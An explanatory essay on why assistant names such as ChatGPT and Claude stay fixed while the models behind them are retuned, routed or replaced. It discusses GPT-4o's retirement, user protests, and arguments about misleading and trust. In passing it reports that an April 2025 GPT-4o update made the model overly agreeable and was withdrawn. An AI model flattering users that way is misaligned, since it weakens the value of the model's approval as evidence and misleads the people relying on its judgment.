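# Lasting assistant names such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the changing models behind them

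## What stands behind an assistant's name

An AI assistant is a program that people talk to in ordinary language to ask questions, get help with writing or hand over a piece of work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. A large language model generates the assistant's answers. The model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a company sets by training it on text and then on judgments about which answers are good. Companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, but they keep the assistant's name. OpenAI has used the name ChatGPT since November 2022 and has changed the model behind it many times, sometimes in the middle of a conversation.

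Critics of keeping one name across changing models argue that it leads users to expect the same behavior and values from something that has changed. Defenders reply that showing users only the assistant's name, and not the model's, serves most people best. Others would keep the name as long as the company discloses what it changes. Judging between these views requires knowing each of the things the name stands for.

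### The parts of the system

Suppose someone with a paid account opened ChatGPT in mid-October 2026 and asked for a recipe without touching any menu. ChatGPT is the *product name*, the name of the assistant or app that the user sees. The recipe came from GPT-6 Sol, which is a *model name*, the name of a trained model or model family. GPT-6 Sol was the *default model*, the one used when the user hasn't chosen a model. The user could have chosen another in the *model picker*, a menu of models and levels of effort (how long the model works on a problem before it replies). The picker showed GPT-6 Sol only as "GPT-6", and OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warns people looking for the model that it "is not labeled Sol".

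A model name does not identify a single model either, because companies keep training a model after its release and publish the result under the same name. A *dated version* is a release that is identified by a date and does not change afterwards. Software developers can request one when they connect their own programs to a model through OpenAI's programming interface, the API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protests over the model GPT-4o, discusses the API names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to the fixed release of 20 November 2024, and chatgpt-4o-latest, which referred to the updated version then in use in ChatGPT. People who use the app cannot request a dated version.

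The company places a *system prompt* before the user's first message. These written instructions, which the user does not normally see, can make the same model chatty or curt. The company may also use a *router*, software that chooses which model answers each message. *Fallback* means handing a request to another model because a safety check flagged it or the user reached a usage limit.

Companies document all this unevenly. They usually publish a *system card*, a technical and safety report, with a new model. A *specification* is a company's published statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A *changelog*, also called release notes, is a public, dated list of changes to a product or model. Companies add some changes to it late and never add others. A *silent change* alters what produces the answers without the company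 telling the user.

### Kinds of change under one name

The simplest kind of change is a new default model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, GPT-5 began answering users' next messages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, conversations that began with a retired model continue on a newer one, so a thread from 2024 keeps its title and history while a different model writes the new replies.

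Retuning is harder to notice because the model's name stays the same too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. When OpenAI released the first, it said that users tended to prefer the new answers, but that it could not say exactly how they differed from the old ones and was still working out how to measure and describe such changes. Another update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI withdrew a third on 29 April 2025, four days after releasing it, because it made the model overly agreeable. OpenAI also retuned GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 to sound more measured, GPT-5.3 Instant in March to use fewer teasing phrases, and GPT-5.5 Instant in May to ramble less.

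The same notes have an entry for 6 June 2025 about the rollback of a version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI had deployed that version less than a week earlier and withdrew it because its monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The notes have no entry for the version's release, so anyone who relied on them learned of the change only after it had been reversed.

A company can also keep the same model and rewrite its system prompt, as OpenAI did on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It can also reduce the time a model spends thinking. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI did this to GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by mistake, at a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more thinking. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, and the first entry about the matter in its model release notes has that date. Extended had provided less thinking for 25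 days, while every name on the screen stayed the same.

Unlike these, routing and fallback change the model for only some messages. GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT as a system that switched between models automatically. OpenAI has since dropped most of that switching for individual users, but it still reserves the right to switch for safety. In spring 2026, subscribers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking fell back to GPT-5.4 mini, which was not available in the model picker. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of its strongest models, most Claude apps pass flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

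The specifications for how an assistant should behave also change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026. The October 2025 revision added a section discouraging language likely to feed isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A revision changes the standard for ChatGPT's conduct, but the company still has to train or instruct a model to follow it before answers change.

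### ChatGPT's default models since 2024

The succession of defaults, with the smaller steps left out, runs as follows.

- 13 May 2024: OpenAI releases GPT-4o. It stays the default for 451 days, by Wu's count longer than any other model except possibly the original one of 2022, which the count excludes.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default for everyone who is logged in.
- 11 December 2025: GPT-5.2 Instant becomes the default for free users and for Go, the cheapest subscription, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).
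- May 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default for all users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*.
- August 2026: free users start to move from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026). Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans get a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol.
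- 7 October 2026: GPT-6 Sol begins to reach paying users, and GPT-6 Luna follows for Free and Go a day later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.
- 23 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Sol begins to reach most paid plans, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布 GPT-6.2 Sol 登陆 ChatGPT*.

In early December 2026, free users could not tell from OpenAI's October release note and its help page about models which model was answering them. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Luna for free users in the release note, but the help page, which it has edited since GPT-6.2 came out, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go. OpenAI may have neglected to correct that line, or the move to GPT-6 Luna may not have happened as announced.

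OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time was on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and also removed the model picker, so users could not switch back to an earlier model. Paying users protested, and within a week they had GPT-4o back, first through a switch in the settings and then as a standard entry in a restored picker. TechRepublic's *Paid ChatGPT Users* reports the return under a headline describing GPT-4o as "back as default", but GPT-5 remained the default. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o again.

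On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That is a small share of a very large number, and if that percentage is of all users, the total includes the many on free accounts, who had not regained access when the model was restored in August 2025. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, the assistants that customers set up for their own purposes. Everyone else lost it on 13 February, 641 days after its release by Wu's count, which includes the days in August 2025 when the model was unavailable. Keep4o, the user movement against the removal, had been campaigning since the model first disappeared that August.

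The movement's name doesn't make clear exactly what it wanted to keep. OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026. When Wu wrote, the newest fixed release of GPT-4o still available to developers was from 20 November 2024, before all the retuning of 2025. The GPT-4o that people were talking to in its last year has no dated version.

### One model name, two models

In August 2026 the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" came to refer to two different models. OpenAI had begun to add a second name to each model to indicate its size and price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, cheap one. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach paying ChatGPT users on 9 July. On 6 August OpenAI retuned it, but only in Chat, the app's tab for ordinary conversation. The earlier version remained in the same app's ChatGPT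 Work, a mode for longer tasks such as preparing documents, and in Codex, its programming tool. From that day, a Plus subscriber who selected "GPT-5.6 Sol" got the retuned model in Chat and the earlier one in Work.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the version of Sol in Work and Codex is not changing. It describes the new version as more focused, more careful with facts and readier to correct the user where agreeing would not help. OpenAI also trained the new version to avoid romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18. Some of these changes are matters of style, but whether an assistant will contradict someone or engage in romantic roleplay with a teenager is closer to what most people would mean by its values. It is less clear how much the two versions differ. OpenAI reports that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, the new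 Sol gave 68% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, but the announcement gives no accuracy figure comparing it with the Sol in Work and Codex.

The arrangement occurred more than once. According to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026), OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation to Chat in November and left the models in Work and Codex unchanged. GPT-6.2 Sol had appeared in those two about a week earlier.

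### How ChatGPT and Claude use their names

OpenAI now calls its product ChatGPT and its models GPT followed by a number. People, including journalists, still combine the two names. One example is TechRadar's headline *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), although OpenAI has no model called ChatGPT-5.6.

The ChatGPT app has not always made it clear which model is in use. In March 2026 OpenAI redesigned the model picker to show "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro" instead of model names, and put the version in a further menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. One option in that menu was "Latest", which then meant GPT-5.4. By early December it meant GPT-6.2 for paying users whom the new version had reached, so anyone among them who had left the menu on "Latest" changed models without doing anything. Users who had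 picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it, but TechRadar reports that OpenAI will retire that model on 23 December 2026.

Anthropic uses the name Claude for its app, the family that includes all its models, and a character. Each model's full name adds a model name and version number after "Claude", as in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers request Claude Fable 5.2 as claude-fable-5-2. Anthropic's constitution sets out what the character should value and how it should behave, and the character is meant to outlast any one release.

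The two naming schemes could mislead in different ways. A ChatGPT user who never opens a menu learns nothing about the model from the name, though the name doesn't imply much about it either. A Claude user sees a version number, which is a fair hint that something has changed, but the same personal name comes before it each time. The remark "Claude has become colder" could be about the app, the change from one version to the next, or somebody the speaker feels they know.

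Some product names involve more than one company. Apple's software passes some requests to ChatGPT, and according to 9to5Mac, the model handling them changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the iPhone system iOS 26. The name Microsoft Copilot has covered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic since September 2025, when Microsoft added Anthropic's to the office version.

### The question

When an assistant keeps its name, users can correctly infer that the company, their account and their stored conversations are the same. But a user may also assume that the assistant would give her the same advice in October as it did in May, or that it is still as careful about medicines and as willing to tell her she is wrong. None of this follows from the name. If few people assume it, the name misleads few. If many do, they may still be mostly right, because successive models may be similar enough. To find out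 whether keeping the name misleads users, one can study separately what they infer from it and whether those inferences are true.

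## The view that a lasting name misleads users

Some of the sharpest statements of this view come from ChatGPT subscribers who noticed GPT-5 answering messages they had meant for GPT-4o. One objected in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that the screen still showed "GPT‑4o". The writer would accept GPT-5 but claimed "the right to know who I'm talking to", and called it a betrayal to swap an assistant's "soul" and keep its name. Another subscriber, who had chosen GPT-4o for its personality and empathy, called the substitution "misleading, deceptive, non-transparent, and unethical" in *There’s been no official announcement, no consent*.

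Journalists and bloggers also treated the change as a matter of trust. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described the launch of GPT-5 as a "product and trust crisis". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called it "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that people who already relied on a model for life advice could suffer a loss if a company took it away without warning.

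Much of this anger was about loss, and a company can take away a favorite model without misleading anyone. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on a live stream, and people who mourned GPT-4o knew it was gone. The forum posts come closer to alleging deception, but they concern a model name. A menu that shows "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 answers misidentifies the model, although the subscriber who called this deceptive also reported that the app listed GPT-5 under the answers. The view that a lasting name misleads extends the complaint to the names ChatGPT and Claude, which never misidentify the model in that way, and to users who have never heard of GPT-4o and notice no change.

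### What the name may imply

A user who opens an assistant under a familiar name may infer, correctly, that the same company is responsible for it, which tells her where to take a complaint. She may also infer that the standard of quality is the same, and critics of the lasting name mostly accept this inference. Companies generally replace models to improve them, though they sometimes fall short, as OpenAI did when it cut a setting's thinking time by mistake. The critics dispute the belief that the assistant advising her now has the same values, and weighs things in the same way, as the one that advised her before.

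It is debatable whether a name amounts to a promise about character. Heymann (2011), in *Naming, Identity, and Trademark Law*, writes that the law is mostly concerned with a name's ability to identify something, and intervenes only when people are confused or the essential nature of the thing changes. She doubts that the law should also regulate the associations a name has gathered. If her distinction is applied to assistants, critics must hold that character is part of the essential nature of what the name identifies, while defenders can treat it as one association among many. The critics have the stronger argument about Claude, because Anthropic itself uses the name for a lasting character, but their case is weaker for ChatGPT.

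It is difficult to say what would have to persist for the character to be the same. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, a user meets a new entity whenever she starts a new conversation, even if the company hasn't changed the model. Strict identity is therefore too demanding a standard, because the name would mislead her each time she started a new conversation.

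The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a user has a lasting partner even within one conversation. He imagines a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time, and a doctor who claims that passing on full transcripts makes the next doctor the same person. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a reply to Birch, objects that the comparison is unfair unless the next doctor also has exactly the same brain state, because the same model produces every step of a chatbot's conversation. With that condition added, the reply argues, memory, intention and character may overlap enough to count as continuity on the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory. This defense no longer applies when a company replaces the model. When GPT-5 took over a conversation begun with GPT-4o, its position was close to that of a new doctor reading the previous doctor's transcripts.

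The argument that a lasting name misleads users depends only on how the assistant behaves. Two doctors who trained together and follow the same guidelines may give a patient the same advice, even though they are different people. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) separates whether a technical system continues from whether the user still perceives the same partner. Neither question settles whether the partner behaves as before. If a user expects the same caution, candor and sympathy and does not get them, the name has misled her, regardless of whether the assistant counts as the same entity.

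People keep their names when their views change, but a friend who has changed her mind about vaccines can usually remember what she used to think and explain why she stopped thinking it. A new model may have the transcript of the old one's advice, but it did not form its own judgments by reconsidering that advice. The comparison with people only partly supports the critics, because some people change abruptly, after a stroke for instance, and cannot explain it. They still keep their names, and their families tell their friends what to expect.

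### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case against the lasting name runs like this:

1. A user who sees the same name believes that the assistant's character and values are the same.
2. After some changes of model, the belief is false.
3. The belief affects what the user does. She follows advice that she would otherwise have checked, for example, or confides something that she would have kept to herself.
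4. The company could easily correct the belief and does not.

Critics conclude that the company misleads its users and is at fault for doing so. Whether users hold the belief and act on it, whether it is false, and how hard it would be to correct are questions of fact that need evidence. The blame rests on a moral premise missing from the list, that a company ought to correct a false belief its own naming encourages when it can do so easily. Calling the belief false also requires a judgment about how much an assistant may change before its character counts as different.

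The argument doesn't require most users to hold the belief. Platformer put ChatGPT's audience in August 2025 at 700 million people a week, so if one in a hundred held it, the name would mislead seven million people. That could be a large wrong, though it would be odd to say that the name misleads "users" in general if 99 in 100 understood it.

Newspapers and bands give reason to doubt that a lasting name makes people believe that what it refers to hasn't changed. The New York Post was liberal until Rupert Murdoch bought it in 1976, and then became conservative under the same name. Fleetwood Mac played blues in the 1960s and pop in the later 1970s. Readers and listeners know that staff and members come and go, so they don't take the name as a promise about opinions or style. If people understand assistants in the same way, the critics are wrong that a lasting name misleads users.

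Pace seems a poor way to distinguish assistants from newspapers and bands, which some say change gradually. The sale of the Post was abrupt, and no reader could have missed its results for long. A series of small retunings, like those of GPT-4o, is harder to notice than one large replacement. Whether the work is public matters more. All readers of a newspaper see the same editorials, and rival papers comment on them. Anyone can hear a band's new record before buying a ticket. An assistant's answers are private, and a user may ask about her heart twice a year. If the assistant has become less cautious about chest pain, she has no earlier answer to the same question to compare with the new one, and she can't see what it tells other people.

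Ordinary software lies between these cases. A word processor keeps its name through hundreds of updates, but its users can see when a button has moved. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, contrast such updates with changes to an AI model, which can be subtle and give no visible sign, leaving people to act on outdated assumptions. Software makers also make silent changes, for example to how a program compresses photographs, but few users have formed a view of what that compression is like.

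### Misleading without lying

A company does not lie by keeping a name. The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what she *implicates*, or means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan will naturally conclude that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. If she does have to work but knows she will go to the party anyway, she has misled him without lying.

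A company that shows the name "ChatGPT" at the top of a screen says less than Barb did. The name is not a sentence, and the sentence it stands for, "This is ChatGPT", is true. Grice reserved the term "implicature" for what people mean by saying something, but the encyclopedia notes that people can also express things by not saying something. A company conveys continuity in this looser way when it shows the familiar name above old conversations and doesn't tell users that the model has changed.

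A speaker can usually cancel what she would otherwise have implied. If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, Alan would not have concluded that she was staying away. A company could likewise put a notice under the name saying that a new model now answers and may judge some matters differently. This notice would not contradict the name, so continuity of character is not part of the name's literal meaning.

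In a chapter of *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), Saul asks whether misleading is any better than lying. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines a liar, leaving aside figures of speech and slips of the tongue, as someone who says something she believes to be false in a setting where she guarantees its truth. Saul's example of misleading without lying is President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was true if the relationship had ended. Saul denies that careful wording of this kind generally makes a deception morally better because, as Webber (2023) summarizes her argument, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or much in the means used. She allows exceptions for special contexts, and people have in mind cases such as a witness under oath.

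People who think misleading is less bad often say that the hearer draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility. Saul argues that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in view than when the victim kept to safe streets. Saul's reviewer objects that a person can be mugged without doing anything, whereas a hearer has to form the false belief. This objection has some force for assistant names, because a user who infers a lasting character from the bare name "ChatGPT" supplies nearly all of the inference herself. It has less force where the company has given the assistant a personal name and published a description of its character.

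Saul's comparison concerns deliberate deception, but companies have an ordinary reason to keep a name that people recognize. A fault that better fits this case is *negligent misleading*, which Saul describes in a talk on misleading statistics, *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021). It means making a claim that is likely to mislead, without taking enough care to ensure that it isn't. In her example, a public health official truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are declining, without considering listeners who don't realize that tests have been in short supply. Saul expects more care from officials, journalists and doctors than from the general public because they are in a position to check. So is a company that tests each model before release. Negligence is therefore an easier charge to support than deceit, but it still depends on how likely the name is to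 mislead.

### Trust that the new model did not earn

Suppose a woman who takes several medicines has asked ChatGPT a hundred questions over a year and checked every answer with her pharmacist. Sixty questions were about which medicines she could combine, and all the answers were correct. Forty were about doses, and ten of those answers were wrong. She sensibly stops checking answers about combinations but keeps checking those about doses. Then OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT. Over her next hundred questions, split the same way, the new model makes five mistakes, half as many as the old one, but three of them are about combinations. She catches the two about doses and acts on the other three.

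The assistant has improved on average, but the user is worse off because she still decides what to check based on where the old model was reliable. Her checks would have caught every mistake the old model made, but they miss some of the new model's.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor with the same problem. The doctor uses a system that predicts which patients will have to return to the hospital, and learns over a year to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its errors on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues measure such disruption with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the invented case of the medicines, if the old model would also have made the new one's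 two mistakes about doses, the score is 87 out of 90, or about 97%. Even with a score that high, the new model makes three mistakes in places the user has stopped checking.

They also tested the effect on online workers, who judged 150 objects as defective or not with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. Workers could instead get the correct answer another way, for no reward. To earn money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than they would have without the update if it introduced no new errors, but worse if it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right.

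Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and few users can know a chatbot's weak points that precisely. In that respect, the experiment probably overstates how much learned trust users have to misplace. But the workers saw after each object whether they had been right, which helped them relearn, while the woman with the medicines may get no such feedback until she feels ill.

Trust in an assistant's values can carry over in the same way. Someone who has found that an assistant objects to bad plans will take its approval as a sign that a plan is good. During the four days of GPT-4o's overly agreeable update, its approval was weaker evidence than it had been the week before, though no name had changed.

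A defender of the lasting name could answer that the health assistant is the same system, since it does the same job at least as well. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offers a criterion that can support this answer. An AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same commitments (to accuracy, fairness or safety, for example) and the same level of trustworthiness in meeting them. In a simplified version with accuracy as the only commitment, the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. The health assistant went from 90% to 95%, so it stayed at level 1 and counts as the same system. Adding a separate commitment to 90% accuracy on combinations would not change this result, because the new model still gets 57 of those 60 questions right. Only a stricter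 commitment, such as 99%, would make it a different system.

Under Ferrario's criterion, whether two versions count as the same system depends on which commitments someone has written down, and how strictly. Ferrario imagines a company that adapts an assistant for a second country by adding content moderation and a new commitment to user safety. The chief executive calls the result "just another version", while the engineers insist that there are now two systems, and Ferrario leans toward the engineers' view. Users take no part in such discussions. The woman with the medicines is relying on a commitment the company doesn't know about, that the assistant is safe to trust on drug combinations.

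However, the name is only part of the cause of her mistakes. It contributes only if a different name or a notice would have led her to check with the pharmacist again, which is uncertain. According to research reviewed in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people often assume that a system has improved and keep trusting it even when an update has made it worse. She might have checked less if she had been told that a better model had arrived.

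### Correcting the belief

The easiest correction is to show users which model is answering. After the protests of August 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would begin to do this, and Platformer welcomed the idea on the principle that companies should offer transparency where they can't offer control. The following month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement that Willison reposted that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. Being able to ask helps users who already suspect a change, but the argument that a lasting name misleads is mostly about users who don't suspect one.

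Most users also learn very little from a model's name. To correct a user's belief that the assistant is as careful about medicines as before, a company would have to say whether it is. OpenAI could not describe even its first retuning of GPT-4o that precisely. Critics who call such a correction easy have usually shown only that a company can easily announce that a model has changed. It is much harder to describe the change in terms that would have helped the woman with the medicines.

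Giving every new model a new assistant name would also create false beliefs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro to respond faster and to let several agents work on parts of a task at once. If the update had come with a new name, users might have expected a different temperament as well. A new name can also lead users to think a product has improved when it hasn't. Ferrario imagines a fitness app whose recommendations have deteriorated because of a fault. Its engineers replace the model and restore the app to its original standard, and the marketing team then proposes to relaunch it as a new version at a higher price. The app is a new system by Ferrario's criterion, but subscribers would pay more for the quality they had at the start.

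Renaming would also have to be frequent. Many paying ChatGPT users had their default model change three times between August and November 2026. A user who retested her assistant at every new name would usually be asking her pharmacist to check answers that had not changed, and she might well have given up by the time a change affected the answers about her medicines.

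## The view that most users want one name and no visible model

In Rachitsky's podcast interview *Nick Turley*, recorded the day before GPT-5 came out, the head of ChatGPT recalled that the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until the night before its release. OpenAI expected little of it, and a literal name suited a research demonstration. The name would have been outdated within months, when GPT-4 arrived. The people who run ChatGPT now believe that most of its users want a single name and don't want to have to know which model is behind it.

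### The case as product makers put it

Altman stated this view in a February 2025 post. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote, promising a return to "magic unified intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that AI should "just work", according to a copy of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*. At the time, OpenAI offered two families of models, the GPT series for quick replies and the o-series of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Altman wanted to merge them into systems that would decide how long to think.

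By May 2025, before ChatGPT's model menu was shortened, it had grown to seven models for paying subscribers. Some names were easy to confuse, such as 4o and o4-mini, and the numbers didn't always follow release order, since GPT-4.1 was newer than GPT-4.5. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley told Heath that having to match a model to each question was "really cognitively overwhelming" for the average user, and that people had repeatedly asked OpenAI to choose for them. "They're coming for a product, not a set of models," he said. A few days earlier, he had told Rachitsky that the average user had probably been on GPT-4o for a while and probably didn't think about the model at all.

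Some commentators compare the model to the engine of a hired car. A passenger wants to arrive and doesn't ask how many cylinders the engine has. The comparison works well for speed and cost. It works less well for advice, because a different model may recommend something else, while the car's destination doesn't depend on its engine.

A model menu can also harm the people who ignore it. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about using AI, on the "surprising number" of people who had never seen what AI could do because they were "stuck on GPT-4o". Willison also blamed the picker for leaving many users on a default model that was then a year old. These people could have had better answers to hard questions for months, in some cases at no extra cost, if they had known which model to choose.

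On this view, users can take a lasting name as a promise that the service will get better. Someone who relies on a weather forecast expects the forecasters to adopt better methods without consulting her first. A TidBITS article expressed the hope that OpenAI could make ChatGPT seem the same while improving its performance behind the scenes, and so spare people some "tech whiplash". The article also noted that people are very good at detecting changes of personality. OpenAI would therefore have to improve a model's abilities without altering its manner, and in the week of GPT-5's launch many users thought the company had failed to do so.

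### What the router's figures measure

The best usage evidence for this view came three days after GPT-5 launched. Willison (2025) quoted Altman as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. GPT-5's router was now sending some questions to a reasoning model without the user asking for one.

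Plus subscribers were paying for a menu that included reasoning models, but on a typical day 93% of them had used none. Willison took the numbers to show how few people had ever used the picker to move up from GPT-4o. The numbers suggest that a menu of model names is a poor way to match people with the model that suits their question.

The figures are much weaker evidence of what users wanted. They count users whose questions reached a reasoning model, whether the user or the router chose it, and don't record whether the user liked the result. They also date from a week when many people were trying out a new product and limits on use were changing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests sharply and then, after criticism, raised it to 3,000 messages a week.

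Four months later OpenAI withdrew the router from its Free and Go plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on Wired's reporting, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and people didn't want to wait. OpenAI told Wired that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, but in its release notes it gave a different reason, "To maximize choice". Free users could still select Thinking from a menu, though under 1% of them had used a reasoning model on a given day before the router arrived.

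The withdrawal complicates the argument that menus deprive people of better models. Some free users apparently didn't want those models, at least if they had to wait for them. Still, few of them cared to manage models themselves. OpenAI did this for them less well than it had hoped, and the model it judged best for a question was not always the one that kept people coming back.

It also ended a safety measure for these users. The router had been sending messages that showed signs of distress to models better suited to them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. If so, the users lost nothing, but those who never think about models were relying on OpenAI's word without knowing it.

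Paying users kept the router longer. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users too, keeping only the switches made for safety. Altman's original plan, to offer one name and let software choose how much reasoning each question gets, had lasted 13 months for these users.

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of users used GPT-4o each day. It did not say which users it was counting, and the meaning of the figure depends heavily on that.

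ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and a billion a year later. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, between 700,000 and a million people were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, and fewer if it meant 0.1% of daily users. Both the weekly and daily counts include free users, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

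Suppose, for illustration, that one user in twenty was paying. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, it would be about 700,000 people, taking the lower total of 700 million, or 2% of those who had the option. If OpenAI had instead counted only paying users, 0.1% would be about 35,000 people.

A daily figure also misses some people who don't use the model every day. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every Sunday would be counted on only one day in seven. And since September 2025, OpenAI had been sending some sensitive messages to other models even when the user had picked GPT-4o, so some people who liked GPT-4o may have stopped choosing it.

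Even on the reading most generous to GPT-4o's admirers, though, the great majority of people who could have chosen it on a given day did not. OpenAI says it had used the admirers' feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If people switched because the newer models had what they liked about GPT-4o, they were attached to its manner rather than the model itself, and a company can keep that manner under one name as the models change. But we can't tell from the percentage how many people switched for this reason and how many gave up.

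### From model names to a slider

OpenAI's menus since 2025 show how far it has taken the idea. After the protests of August 2025, it gave paying users a picker with three modes, Auto, Fast and Thinking, and Altman predicted that most would want Auto. The redesign of March 2026 replaced model names with Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching and the older models under a button labeled "Configure". In April OpenAI put the menu beside the text box. On 10 June it dropped the word "Thinking". According to OpenAI, Thinking Standard became "Medium", Thinking Extended became "High" and Thinking Heavy, for Pro subscribers, became "Extra High".

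GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking were still separate models under the new labels. Someone who went from Instant to Medium changed models, although the labels suggested only more effort.

In August OpenAI made the labels accurate. The retuned GPT-5.6 Sol gave both quick and slow answers to Plus and Pro users, who chose between them with a slider. Free users got a Think button that gave GPT-5.6 Luna more time. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like waiting for a fuller answer rather than "switching to a different model with its own tone or style". Hiding the model is easiest to defend in this arrangement, because moving the slider did not change the model.

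With GPT-6 in October, that was no longer true at the top of the scale. According to OpenAI's help page, "GPT-6" meant GPT-6 Sol from Instant up to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. Plus subscribers, whose plan has no Pro level, still had a single model on their slider. For a time that autumn, OpenAI also replaced "Latest" in the menu with "GPT-6", which made a version number visible again.

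### What staying on the default proves

Turley had good reason to think that most people left the menu alone, but that didn't show that they didn't mind which model they got. He admitted to Heath that he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model, as opposed to the product as a whole. GPT-4o had been the default, so people who were fond of it had no reason to open the menu. In OpenAI's usage data they looked the same as people who had never heard of it, and OpenAI could tell the two groups apart only after it removed the model.

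Turley told Heath that usage and growth still looked great in the days after the launch. He sensibly concluded that the data might not adequately show how the most committed users feel, so a company also has to spend time where they talk to one another. The data might not adequately show how the quieter majority feel either. People who rely on an assistant for advice and notice that it has changed may keep using it because they have nothing better.

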